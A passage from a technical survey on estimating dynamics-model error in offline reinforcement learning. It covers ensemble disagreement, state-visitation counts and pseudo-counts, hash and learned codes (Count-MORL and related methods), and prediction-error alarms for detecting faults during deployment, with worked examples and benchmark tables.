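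The predicted variance in this model is no use as a replacement. The code trains it by drawing a prediction $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, and minimising the squared error. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon - s')^2\big] = (\mu - s')^2 + \sigma^2$$

which is smallest at $\sigma = 0$ whatever the true noise. The robot's penalty ignores the predicted variance, so this fault does not affect it. Singh used ten 20-second recordings of one robot with one gait and trained no policy, so the cost of the undersized penalty is unknown.

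These results are compatible with those of Benechehab and colleagues, who found that errors were overestimated when they measured the full ensemble spread, including predicted variance, one step ahead. Singh measured only ensemble disagreement, which was too small even at one step and much too small over long forecasts.

Disagreement can also be misleading in models that learn from images. These models usually compress each image into a latent state, a learned list of numbers, and make their predictions in that form. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the latent model behind Dreamer, a widely used family of such agents, on four simulated control tasks. When rollouts started in unfamiliar states, the model's predictions tended to drift back towards familiar ones, even though the real environment did not. Disagreement then fell while the gap between the imagined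 and real trajectories stayed large. If the familiar states also had high rewards, the model overestimated the return.

Low disagreement late in a rollout is thus no evidence that the rollout is still realistic. But MOPO's theory requires only the error of each single step from the imagined state, so a penalty could still work if disagreement is high at the step where the rollout becomes unrealistic. Berger and colleagues do find that disagreement captures uncertainty about individual steps. Their evidence for the drift is mostly visual, and they say this observation is not yet definitive.

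*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports the rank correlation between ensemble disagreement and prediction error across five training runs of one latent model. The correlation was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy for the task, but 0.027 when they were random, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. Disagreement tracked error less well when either the starting situation or the actions were less familiar. Combining disagreement with a score for how well the data supported each state ranked errors better overall than disagreement alone, so in this model, familiarity provided information about error that disagreement did not.

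## State-visitation counts, exact and approximate

Visitation counts do not depend on what a dynamics model has learned, and in an environment with finitely many states they give a proven bound on the model's error. On a robot, exact states almost never repeat, so the agent has to count groups of similar states instead. How well the count works depends mostly on how the agent groups them.

### The error bound for finite problems

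When an action in some state can lead to a finite number of next states, the simplest dynamics model is a table of frequencies. If the action was taken there 100 times and led to a particular next state 30 times, the table gives that next state a probability of 0.3. Chance deviations partly cancel, so their total over $n$ visits grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, and dividing by $n$ leaves an error in the frequency proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a next state with true probability $p$, the standard deviation of the frequency is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At $p = 0.5$ this is 0.05 after 100 visits and 0.005 after 10,000.

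The L1 error of the whole table entry is the sum of $|\hat p(s') - p(s')|$ over all next states. It runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the total variation distance on its 0-to-1 scale. It also equals twice the largest amount by which the table overstates the probability of any set of next states, which makes it easy to bound. For one fixed set, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an overstatement of $\epsilon/2$ or more to $e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$. There are $2^K - 2$ sets to consider, leaving out the empty set and the full set, where no error is possible. The chance that any of them goes wrong is therefore at most $(2^K-2)\,e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

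$$\lVert \hat p - p \rVert_1 \le \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln\big((2^K-2)/\delta\big)}{n}}$$

With 10 possible next states and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the bound is 0.45 at 100 visits and 0.045 at 10,000. At 4 visits the formula gives 2.2, which is above the maximum possible error of 2, so the bound is uninformative. For the bound to hold for 1,000 state-action pairs at once, each pair needs a $\delta$ that is 1,000 times smaller, which raises the bound at 100 visits from 0.45 to 0.58.

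This is an upper bound on the error, and often a very loose one. In a deterministic environment, a single visit makes the table entry exactly right. The $1/\sqrt{n}$ law describes errors that come from random outcomes, so it doesn't describe the error when a method applies it to a deterministic simulator.

### A bonus when exploring, a penalty offline

Exploration algorithms add a term of this size to the reward, and offline algorithms subtract it. Martin, Narayanan S. and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a well-known exploration algorithm for finite problems, MBIE-EB, which estimates the rewards $\hat R$ and dynamics $\hat p$ from experience and then solves

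$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}} + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a')$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the count and $\beta$ is a constant. The offline algorithm in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) runs the same kind of calculation on a fixed dataset but subtracts a penalty at each update.

Suppose one action has an estimated reward of 0.6 from 100 visits and another has 0.7 from 4 visits. With $\beta = 1$, the terms $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ are 0.1 and 0.5. An exploring agent adds them to the estimates, getting 0.7 and 1.2, and tries the unfamiliar action. An offline agent subtracts them, getting 0.5 and 0.2, and stays with the familiar one.

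Both agents are equally uncertain. The explorer's optimism corrects itself, because each visit raises the count and shrinks the bonus. An offline agent can't correct its mistakes, so it does better to assume the low end of the plausible range. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) accordingly covers upper confidence bounds under online learning and lower confidence bounds under offline learning.

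### Pseudo-counts from a density model

In a large or continuous environment, almost every state has an exact count of zero, so a bonus or penalty based on the count is nearly the same for every state. A pseudo-count avoids this problem by using a density model, which assigns each state a probability based on the states seen so far. The model can assign a fairly high probability to a new state that resembles old ones.

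Let $\rho$ be the probability that the density model gives a state, and $\rho'$ the probability it gives the same state after training on one more observation of it. For ordinary frequencies, a state with count $N$ among $n$ observations would have $\rho = N/n$, and one more observation would make it $\rho' = (N+1)/(n+1)$. The pseudo-count $\hat N$ is the number that makes both equations true for the density model, with $\hat n$ as a pseudo-total:

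$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

The first equation gives $\hat n = \hat N/\rho$. Substituting this into the second and solving for $\hat N$ gives

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

If a state has 10 visits in 1,000 and the density model outputs empirical frequencies, then $\rho = 0.01$ and $\rho' = 11/1001 \approx 0.010989$. The numerator is about 0.00989 and the denominator about 0.000989, so $\hat N = 10$, the actual number of visits.

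Intuitively, one more observation barely changes the density of a familiar state but sharply raises that of a new one. Martin and colleagues credit the formula to Bellemare and colleagues (2016), who applied it to a density model of the raw state.

### Counting features

Martin and colleagues count features of the state instead. They use the same features from which their agent estimates value, because two states should count as similar only if they share whatever determines their value. Their density model multiplies a separate frequency for each feature, with a small correction so that unseen values do not get probability zero:

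$$\rho(s) = \prod_{i} \frac{N_i + \tfrac12}{t+1}$$

Here $t$ is the number of states observed so far and $N_i$ is how many of them had the same value of feature $i$ as $s$.

In their example, the agent has seen the state (0, 1, 0) three times. The unseen state (1, 1, 0) matches it in two features and gets a density of about 0.1, while (1, 0, 1) matches it in none and gets 0.002. The pseudo-count formula converts these densities to counts of 0.49 and 0.08, compared with 3.07 for the state seen three times. Both unseen states get small counts, and the one more similar to the seen state gets the larger count, as it should.

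Multiplying the features as if they were independent lets the method learn from little data, but it can also make unfamiliar combinations look familiar. Suppose a walking robot's data has 500 states with only the left foot on the ground and 500 with only the right. Each foot is down half the time, so every combination gets a density of about 0.25. A state with both feet in the air, which never occurs in the data, gets a pseudo-count of about 375, the same as the two combinations that do occur. Martin and colleagues prove that a state sharing few features with past states must have a low density. That guarantee does not cover new combinations of familiar features, which matter when a policy might exploit the model's errors.

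Their count also covers only the state, so an untried action in a familiar state gets the same count as one tried many times. This matters little for exploration in games but would be a serious flaw in offline reinforcement learning, where untried actions are a main source of problems.

### Hash codes, too coarse and too fine

A hash function assigns each state, or state and action, to one of a fixed set of codes, and the agent counts how many transitions in the data share a code. Tang and colleagues introduced this method for exploration in 2016, using hash functions that tend to give similar states the same code. Choosing how similar two states must be to share a code is difficult.

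In a made-up example, a robot foot's height above the floor ranges from 0 to 10 cm. The dataset has 1,000 transitions spread evenly between 2 and 10 cm and none below 2 cm, where the foot is about to hit the floor and the dynamics change. The hash divides the height range into equal cells, and the penalty for a cell with $n$ transitions is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1 if the cell is empty.

| Cell width | Count at 6.5 cm | Count at 0.5 cm | Penalty at 6.5 cm | Penalty at 0.5 cm |
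|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 625 | 375 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 cm | 125 | 0 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.001 cm | usually 0 | 0 | usually 1 | 1 |

With 5 cm cells, the dangerous height shares a cell with heights where the foot was safely in the air, so its count includes 375 visits from those heights. With 0.001 cm cells, there are 8,000 cells for 1,000 transitions, so about 88% of the cells in the well-covered range are empty and get the full penalty. Only the middle width separates the two heights, and choosing it requires information about where the dynamics change, which the agent cannot get from the counts alone.

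Counting visits is much harder in higher dimensions. Hopper has 11 state variables and 3 action variables, so dividing each into ten intervals gives $10^{14}$ cells for a dataset of about a million transitions. Any usable hash has to merge most of these cells, and training determines which ones a learned hash merges.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation measures novelty without counting. The agent creates a network $f$ with random weights that never change and trains a second network $g$ to predict its output on the inputs in the data. The novelty of an input $x$ is the remaining error:

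$$u(x) = \lVert g(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The function $f$ only has to be fixed, and $g$ has to be able to learn it where $g$ has examples and probably get it wrong elsewhere. The output of $f$ has no meaning of its own.

This is a prediction error, but it avoids two drawbacks of the dynamics model's own error. The target depends only on the input, so environment noise does not affect it, and a $g$ with at least the capacity of $f$ can match it. The agent can also compute the target for any state and action it imagines.

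However, the error does not follow the $1/\sqrt{n}$ law. Suppose each training update at an input removes 10% of the remaining gap between $g$ and $f$, and ignore any effect of other inputs. After 10 updates 35% of the gap is left, and after 100 updates only 0.003%. Since offline training passes over the same data many times, 100 passes over a transition that occurs once shrink the gap as much as one pass over a transition that occurs 100 times. After long training, a low error is therefore evidence that the data contains something similar, but not of how much. That may be enough for a deterministic simulator, but in a noisy environment the amount matters, because a model learned from four visits is much less reliable than one learned from 10,000.

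A low value at an unseen input shows that $g$ generalised correctly to that input. The dynamics model may still be wrong there, because it learns a different function from $g$.

### Count-MORL

In *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Count-based Conservatism*, Kim and Oh (2023) present Count-MORL, which keeps most of MOPO but replaces its predicted standard deviation with a penalty based on hash counts. To their knowledge, they were the first to show that a count penalty works in model-based offline learning with neural networks.

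#### The guarantee

Their theory starts from a finite set $\mathcal M$ of candidate models that includes the true dynamics. If the agent picks the model that best fits the $n(s,a)$ samples at one state and action, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the total variation distance between the learned and true dynamics there is at most

$$C(s,a) = \min\left(1, \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n(s,a)}}\right)$$

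Unvisited pairs get the maximum of 1. With 1,000 candidate models and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.45 at 100 visits, almost the same as in the ten-state example.

Since the agent only has an approximate count $\hat n$, it computes an approximate bound $\hat C$, and $\epsilon$ denotes the largest difference between $C$ and $\hat C$ at any state and action. The penalised reward is

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\hat C(s,a)$$

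and the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises it in the model satisfies

$$\eta[\hat\pi] \ge \max_\pi\left\{\eta[\pi] - \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat p}\big[\hat C(s,a)\big]\right\} - \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon$$

where the average is over the discounted states and actions that $\pi$ visits in the model. This is MOPO's theorem with $\hat C$ as the error estimate and an extra term for miscounting. It fills the gap that MOPO's theory left open, because $\hat C$ is something the agent can calculate.

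The last term, however, can be very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, it equals $19{,}800\,\epsilon$, while the returns of any two policies differ by at most 200. The guarantee is therefore informative only if $\epsilon$ is far below 0.01. A single hash collision can bring $\epsilon$ close to 1, because an unvisited pair has $C = 1$ and may share its code with thousands of transitions. So the guarantee covers accurate counting but does not protect against bad grouping.

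The theory also differs from the algorithm in how the model learns. The bound assumes a separate fit at each state and action from that pair's own samples, whereas a neural network fits all the data together. And assuming that $\mathcal M$ contains the true dynamics rules out a model that is too simple to be right. (The constants are also slightly too small. For rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and a distance between 0 and 1, the penalty should be twice as large, and a bound for one pair needs a smaller $\delta$ to hold for every pair at once.)

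#### The algorithm

1. Train the dynamics models and keep the best five, as in MOPO.
2. Attach an autoencoder to the last hidden layer of each model. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Here the compressed form is $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and rounding each to 0 or 1 gives a $d$-bit code for every state and action.
3. Count how many transitions in the dataset have each code, separately for each model.
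4. During imagined rollouts, look up the count of each state and action under all five models, and compute the average $\bar n$ and standard deviation $\sigma_n$ of the five counts.
5. Set $\hat n$ to $\bar n - 0.5\sigma_n$, $\bar n$ or $\bar n + 0.5\sigma_n$. Subtract $\beta/\sqrt{\hat n}$ from the imagined reward, or $\beta$ if $\hat n$ is not positive.
6. Train the policy with soft actor-critic, as in MOPO.

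For example, if the five counts are 0, 0, 10, 20 and 20, their average and standard deviation are both 10. The three choices of $\hat n$ are 5, 10 and 15, and with $\beta = 1$ the penalties are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.26.

Kim and Oh argue that the low count encourages the policy to leave the data. It raises the penalty on familiar pairs while the penalty on unseen pairs stays at $\beta$, so the gap between the two shrinks. They recommend the low count for poor data, which a good policy has to leave, and the high count for good data.

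The rule can penalize a rarely visited pair more than an unvisited one. A pair with one visit gets the same penalty as a pair with none. But if one model finds a single match and the other four find none, the average is 0.2 and the penalty is $2.2\beta$, more than twice the penalty for a pair with no matches. The published rule omits the theory's cap, which limits the penalty to the value for an unseen pair.

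#### How accurate the counts are

Kim and Oh checked the codes on 8 by 8 grid worlds, where the true counts are known. With 20-bit codes, the approximate count matched the true count for all 256 state-action pairs in all four grids. With shorter codes, some pairs shared a code, although 8 bits would be enough in principle to distinguish them all, so the learned codes use their bits inefficiently.

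That check shows that the codes can keep a small number of distinct states separate. For a robot, the code has to merge states, and there is no true count to compare it with. Kim and Oh instead varied the code length on D4RL. The scores below are averages over all twelve datasets.

| Bits in the code | 16 | 32 | 50 | 64 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 72.8 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 73.2 |

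Short and long codes both do somewhat worse than those in between, as the foot example would suggest, but the differences are generally small. Length mattered more on Hopper medium-expert, where the score was 90.3 with 32 bits and 111.4 with 50.

At the code lengths that scored best, each code typically held 5 to 10 transitions. With so few, the error bound is uninformative for any set of more than seven candidate models, even at 95% confidence. The simulators are also deterministic, so there is no sampling noise for the $1/\sqrt{n}$ law to describe. The penalty is between $0.32\beta$ and $0.45\beta$ for most familiar pairs and $\beta$ for an unseen pair. It therefore mainly distinguishes pairs whose code appears in the data from pairs whose code does not, and its success on D4RL is weak evidence for the $1/\sqrt{n}$ scaling.

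#### Scores against MOPO

Kim and Oh tested Count-MORL on the original D4RL data and its later release. They compared it with MOPO's published scores on the original data and with their own run of MOPO on the later release.

| Dataset | MOPO, original data | Count-MORL, original data | MOPO, later data | Count-MORL, later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 35.4 | 40.5 | 34.0 | 41.0 |
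| HalfCheetah medium | 42.3 | 56.2 | 67.8 | 76.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 53.1 | 59.4 | 66.2 | 71.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 63.3 | 102.9 | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| Hopper random | 11.7 | 11.9 | 7.0 | 30.7 |
| Hopper medium | 28.0 | 82.3 | 20.9 | 103.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 67.5 | 91.1 | 64.2 | 101.7 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 23.7 | 112.1 | 21.9 | 111.4 |
| Walker2d random | 13.6 | 21.5 | 5.6 | 21.9 |
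| Walker2d medium | 17.8 | 80.5 | −0.1 | 87.6 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 39.0 | 76.1 | 67.9 | 87.7 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 44.6 | 102.3 | 4.0 | 112.3 |
| Average | 36.7 | 69.7 | 37.6 | 78.8 |

Count-MORL beats MOPO on every dataset, but MOPO's default settings account for most of the gap. Kim and Oh tuned the penalty weight, code length and rollout length for each dataset, using rollouts of 5 or 20 steps, while MOPO had used 1 or 5. When Lu and colleagues tuned MOPO for each dataset, it averaged 65.2 on the original data, 4.5 points below Count-MORL. On the later data, Ni and colleagues list a retuned MOPO at 70.3, 8.5 points below Count-MORL. Counts plausibly give a modest advantage, but nobody in these comparisons changed only the penalty and tuned both versions equally.

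The main scores on the later data use the best of the three count rules for each dataset, which raises them only slightly. With one rule for all datasets, the average scores are 76.5 for the low count, 77.5 for the plain average and 78.0 for the high count. Kim and Oh did not measure how well the counts rank the dynamics model's true errors, so there is only indirect evidence that counts can be used to find those errors.

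### Grids and learned codes without a dynamics model

Two more recent offline methods use counts but have no dynamics model. They subtract a count-based penalty from the value estimates of actions the policy picks in recorded states. Their scores show whether counts keep the value function from overrating untried actions. That problem is related to errors in a dynamics model, but the scores don't test for those errors.

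*Grid-Mapping Pseudo-Count Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Shen and Huang, 2024) divides the range of each variable into equal cells and combines the cell numbers into a single integer. Its penalty is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln T/n}$, where $T$ is the training episode and $n$ is the count for that integer. Training uses only recorded states, so the method can compute each state's cell once and store it. A model-based method could not do this, because its imagined rollouts would keep producing new states.

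Combining cell numbers into one integer can cause collisions. For example, with two variables of two cells each, the familiar cell (0, 1) and the cell (1, −1), which lies outside the data, both become the integer 1, so an unfamiliar action gets a familiar action's low penalty. Shen and Huang reduce this risk by spacing the integers further apart. With three cells per variable and a spacing of six, a collision requires an action numbered −4 or lower, or 6 or higher, which a policy trained on the data should rarely pick.

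They also prove that the grid penalty approximates a sound uncertainty estimate when the cells are small enough. With a fixed dataset, however, most small cells are empty, as in the last row of the foot example. They acknowledge that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For simulated-hand tasks with 24 or more action variables, their settings list just one partition per action variable, which would put all actions within the data's range into the same cell.

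The count-based method averaged 78.5 on 15 D4RL datasets, against 74.4 for PBRL, which uses an ensemble of ten value functions. It also trained faster, taking 48 seconds per epoch instead of 179.

More troubling, Shen and Huang let the count for a state and action rise as the policy repeatedly selects them during training. They intend the resulting drop in the penalty to make the policy bolder later in training. Online, each selection would produce a real observation, but offline it produces none, so the count no longer measures how much evidence the agent has about the outcome.

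*Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the grid with a learned code. A network turns the state and action into 64 numbers and splits them into four parts. Each part has a codebook, a list of 256 learned vectors, and is replaced by the index of the nearest vector in that list. The agent counts how often each sequence of four indices, such as (17, 203, 5, 88), occurs.

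Four codebooks allow $256^4$ sequences, or about 4.3 billion, while a single codebook allows 256. On a HalfCheetah dataset of expert behaviour, training failed to converge with one or two codebooks and did about equally well with four and eight. The failures are a practical example of a code that is too coarse. With a single codebook, a million transitions would average almost 4,000 per code, so nearly every transition would look familiar.

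Having many possible codes does not help if the network leaves most of them unused. Ordinary training moves only the nearest codebook vector towards each data point, so a vector that is never nearest never improves. Chen and colleagues use fuzzy clustering, which moves every vector in proportion to its membership:

$$w_k = \frac{d_k^{-2}}{\sum_j d_j^{-2}}$$

where $d_k$ is the distance from the data point to vector $k$. With two vectors at distances 1 and 2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The share of vectors in use rose from about 60% to nearly 100%, and without the fuzzy update training did not converge even with four or eight codebooks.

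In the accuracy check, an agent took 10,000 random steps in grid worlds of 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 cells, with and without obstacles, and the estimated counts matched the true counts exactly. But the inputs were grid coordinates and one of four actions, which are already discrete, so the check, as Chen and colleagues describe it, tested the counter (a compact data structure that stores the totals) but not the learned codes.

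The codes may also carry too little information about the state. The decoder receives the true state and only has to reconstruct the action, so training does little to make the code represent the state. Two quite different states with the same action could therefore share a count. That might be acceptable for a method that only evaluates recorded states, but it would be dangerous in imagined rollouts, where the state itself may be unfamiliar.

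On the same 15 datasets, this method averaged 83.3, compared with 78.5 for the grid and 82.3 for SAC-RND, which uses the error from random network distillation as its penalty. The scores vary too much between runs for the one-point lead over SAC-RND to show that this method is better.

| Method | Basis of the count or novelty measure | Dynamics model? | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBIE-EB | Exact state-action pairs | Yes, a table | Adds a bonus to the reward |
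| Martin and colleagues | Features of the state | No | Adds a bonus to the reward |
| Kim and Oh | Learned binary codes | Yes, an ensemble of networks | Lowers the imagined reward |
| Shen and Huang | Grid cells | No | Lowers the value estimate |
| Chen and colleagues | Learned label sequences | No | Lowers the value estimate |

### Distance in a learned latent space

A grid or hash treats two points on either side of a cell boundary as unrelated, however close they are. A penalty based on distance avoids this problem. The agent encodes each state-action pair as a list of numbers $z$, and the penalty is the distance from the imagined point to the nearest encoded point in the data, $D = \min_i \lVert z - z_i \rVert$.

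The justification is an assumption about smoothness. Suppose the true next state changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in the latent space and the model's prediction by at most $\hat L$. If the model's error at the nearest data point is $e_i$, then its error at the imagined point is at most

$$e_i + (L + \hat L)\,D$$

The prediction and the truth can each change by only a limited amount between the two points, so the prediction error can grow by at most the sum of those amounts. Near ground contact, $L$ is so large that the bound is useless. The encoder can cause the same problem by placing two physically different states very close together.

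Distance to the nearest point also ignores the amount of data. In a noisy environment, a point seen once and a point seen 10,000 times both have distance zero. Distance to the fifth-nearest point partly reflects the amount of data, because it is zero only after five exact visits.

### Counts on the five cases

The table applies Count-MORL's rule with exact counts and $\beta = 1$ to the invented cases.

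| Case | Visits | True error | Count penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: noisy but well learned | 10,000 | 0 | 0.01 |
| B: rarely seen, wrong and harmful | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: never seen but correctly predicted | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D: never seen, wrong and harmful | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| E: wrong only in a quantity that affects no reward | 10 | 3 | 0.32 |

Counts do very well on A, where predicted variance did worst. The penalty there is 0.01 because the agent has plenty of data, and noise does not affect it. Counts also raise the penalty at D, which every ensemble estimate missed. C gets the same penalty as D, since both have zero visits. Kidambi and colleagues list the ability to improve a policy in states like C as a strength of their method, but a strict count penalty discourages the policy from using those states.

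The penalty at E is small, which suits the policy, but only by luck. The count doesn't measure rewards, so a harmful error after ten visits would get the same penalty of 0.32.

With approximate counts, the penalty depends on how the hash groups states. If C gets the same code as A, the penalty at C falls to 0.01 and the policy can use a state that the model predicts correctly. If D gets that code, its penalty also falls to 0.01, and the policy can exploit a model error of 3. An ideal hash would group C with the familiar states and keep D separate, but doing that reliably requires knowing what happens at D.

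Codes learned from the dynamics model are especially prone to this problem. Count-MORL computes its codes from the model's hidden layer, where inputs that the model treats alike have similar values. If the model is wrong at D because it treats D like a familiar state, D may well get the same code as that state, and so a count of thousands of visits. A grid over the raw variables would avoid this error, but it would also count C as unseen and, with many dimensions, almost every other state.

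## Prediction error as an alarm while the agent runs

A trained agent acting in the real environment can check each of its model's predictions one step later. The usual aim is to notice that the agent has left familiar states or that the environment has changed, perhaps because a motor has weakened or the floor has become slippery.

Prediction error can detect a sudden change in the environment, which signals computed before the action can't. If a knee motor loses half its power in the middle of a normal stride, the models' predictions still agree and the visitation count is still high, but the next prediction is wrong.

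### An ensemble as the standard for normal behaviour

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built an alarm from the same kind of ensemble that MOPO uses. They call it PEDM, and it works as follows:

1. Run the finished policy for 50 episodes in the unchanged environment, and train five probabilistic dynamics models on 90% of the data.
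2. At each step after deployment, draw 200 possible next states from each model's prediction, making 1,000 in all.
3. After the action, measure the squared error of each sample against the true next state, and keep the smallest.
4. Raise an alarm if this smallest error exceeds a threshold set on the other 10% of the data.

Keeping the smallest error makes the alarm tolerant of noise, because in a noisy but well-modelled state at least one of the 1,000 samples should be close to the actual outcome.

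Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on four simulated control tasks. Partway through each episode, they changed the robot's mass, altered its actions or pushed it with a constant force. The table gives the AUC for telling disturbed steps from normal ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Smallest prediction error, severe disturbance | Variance of the samples, severe disturbance | Distance from the data, severe disturbance | Smallest prediction error, minor disturbance |
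|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Pusher | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Reacher | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

The variance of the samples combines disagreement and predicted variance, and on two tasks it did no better than guessing. Haider and colleagues suspect that the models often make similar, overconfident mistakes in disturbed states, as in case D. Another likely reason is that many disturbed steps start from familiar states, where the models' predictions should agree.

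Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole, fits the second explanation. The policy countered even severe disturbances and lost only 2% of its reward, so it probably stayed close to familiar states. The prediction error still revealed the change, which is a success if the alarm is meant to detect a wrong model, but the model's inaccuracy did little harm here. Minor disturbances, of about 1%, hardly affected the reward on any task, and Haider and colleagues consider it acceptable to miss them.

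### From a good score to a usable alarm

AUC covers every possible threshold, while a deployed alarm needs one. Suppose a normal step exceeds the threshold 1% of the time. If steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 99.996\%$$

and the agent should expect ten of them. Reducing the chance to 1% per episode requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 steps. Estimating that threshold directly would take well over 100,000 normal steps, and Haider and colleagues had between 750 and 5,000 held-out steps per task.

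They tried using the largest held-out error as the threshold. This gave an F1 score (which combines precision and the share of disturbed steps caught, where 1 is perfect) of 0.92 on Cartpole but only 0.60 on HalfCheetah, where using the average held-out error gave 0.83. They attribute this to HalfCheetah's longer episodes, which supplied more normal held-out data and therefore more extreme peaks, raising the threshold and making the alarm less sensitive.

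*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) measured how late the alarm comes with this threshold. It compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault. PEDM was the best at ranking faulty steps above normal ones, with an average AUC of 0.874, compared with 0.720 for ensemble disagreement. But its alarm came an average of 272 steps after the fault, compared with 132 for disagreement, where an alarm that never came counted as 334 steps, the maximum. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps would also have flagged 38% of normal ones.

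A common remedy is to require several exceedances in a row before raising the alarm. The table below assumes independent steps and a 1% false-alarm rate per step. The last three columns give the average number of steps until the alarm when the prediction error at a faulty step has an 80%, 50% or 20% chance of exceeding the threshold.

| Exceedances required in a row | Chance of a false alarm in 1,000 steps | Wait at 80% | Wait at 50% | Wait at 20% |
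|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.996% | 1.3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 9.4% | 2.8 | 6 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.8 | 14 | 155 |

Requiring three high prediction errors in a row nearly eliminates false alarms and adds little delay if the fault is obvious. For a subtle fault, the wait rises from 5 steps to 155. A disturbance that affects only one or two predictions will never trigger the alarm.

The improvement also depends heavily on errors being independent from step to step. A robot's prediction errors tend to come in bursts, for example when a foot lands. Suppose 1% of normal steps still exceed the threshold, but each exceedance has an 80% chance of being followed by another. A 1,000-step episode then has about two bursts, averaging five steps each, and the chance that at least one lasts three or more steps is about 72%, compared with 0.1% if the errors were independent.

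Another option is to average the error over recent steps. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), the same team compared fifteen detectors in six environments. Their new detector combines a model that predicts forwards with one that predicts backwards, measures how unusual the result is for that point in an episode, and averages this over the last 20 steps. It had the highest AUC, 0.958. Averaging added 0.040 at a medium fault severity, but the backward model gave no clear benefit, so they recommend using the forward model alone.

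Comparing each score with what is normal at that point in the episode also matters for evaluation. On lunar-lander episodes with no fault, PEDM and several other detectors tended to give later steps higher scores than earlier ones, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.68. This drift can therefore look like detection when a test compares steps before and after a fault in the same episode. Haider and colleagues tested PEDM this way, but its near-chance detection results on minor disturbances suggest that drift did not contribute much to its results.

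A more principled approach is to limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) presents monitors with such a limit and reports much faster detection than with existing monitors. One general way to obtain the limit is to keep a running product, starting at 1. At each step, the monitor multiplies the product by the probability that some alternative model gave to the outcome, divided by the probability that the agent's model gave. If the agent's model is exactly right, a monitor that raises the alarm when the product reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long the run. A neural network is never exactly right, so small errors could accumulate into a false alarm. The paper uses robust models, which allow for some uncertainty about the dynamics, but the true environment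 may still fall outside the range they allow.

### A threshold from the world model itself

Zollicoffer and colleagues avoid calibration by comparing the world model with a copy of itself that has no memory. They use DreamerV2, a world model that learns from images. At each step, the model predicts a distribution over the current latent state $z$ from a summary $h$ of past images and actions. When the new image $x$ arrives, the model computes a second distribution over $z$ from both $h$ and $x$. The surprise is the KL divergence between the two distributions, which measures how much the new image changes the model's prediction.

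The threshold comes from running the model again with a blank history $h_0$. The alarm goes off when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(z|h,x)\,\Vert\,p(z|h)\big] > D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(z|h,x)\,\Vert\,p(z|h_0)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(z|h,x)\,\Vert\,p(z|h_0,x)\big]$$

Writing each divergence as an average log ratio and cancelling the common term turns the right-hand side into

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z|h,x)}\left[\log \frac{p(z|h_0,x)}{p(z|h_0)}\right]$$

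Both sides now measure how much the image improves the estimate of $z$, but only the left side also uses the history. Normally the history already predicts most of what the image shows, so the left side is small. If the image contradicts the history, the left side can exceed the right.

Suppose an agent turns a key and $z$ records only whether the door is open or shut. The model gives "open" a probability of 98% with the history and 50% with a blank history. With an image alone, it identifies the door's state with 95% confidence.

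| What the image shows | Estimate from history and image | Surprise | Threshold | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door open | 99% open | 0.003 | 0.61 | No |
| Door shut | 90% shut | 3.20 | 0.35 | Yes |

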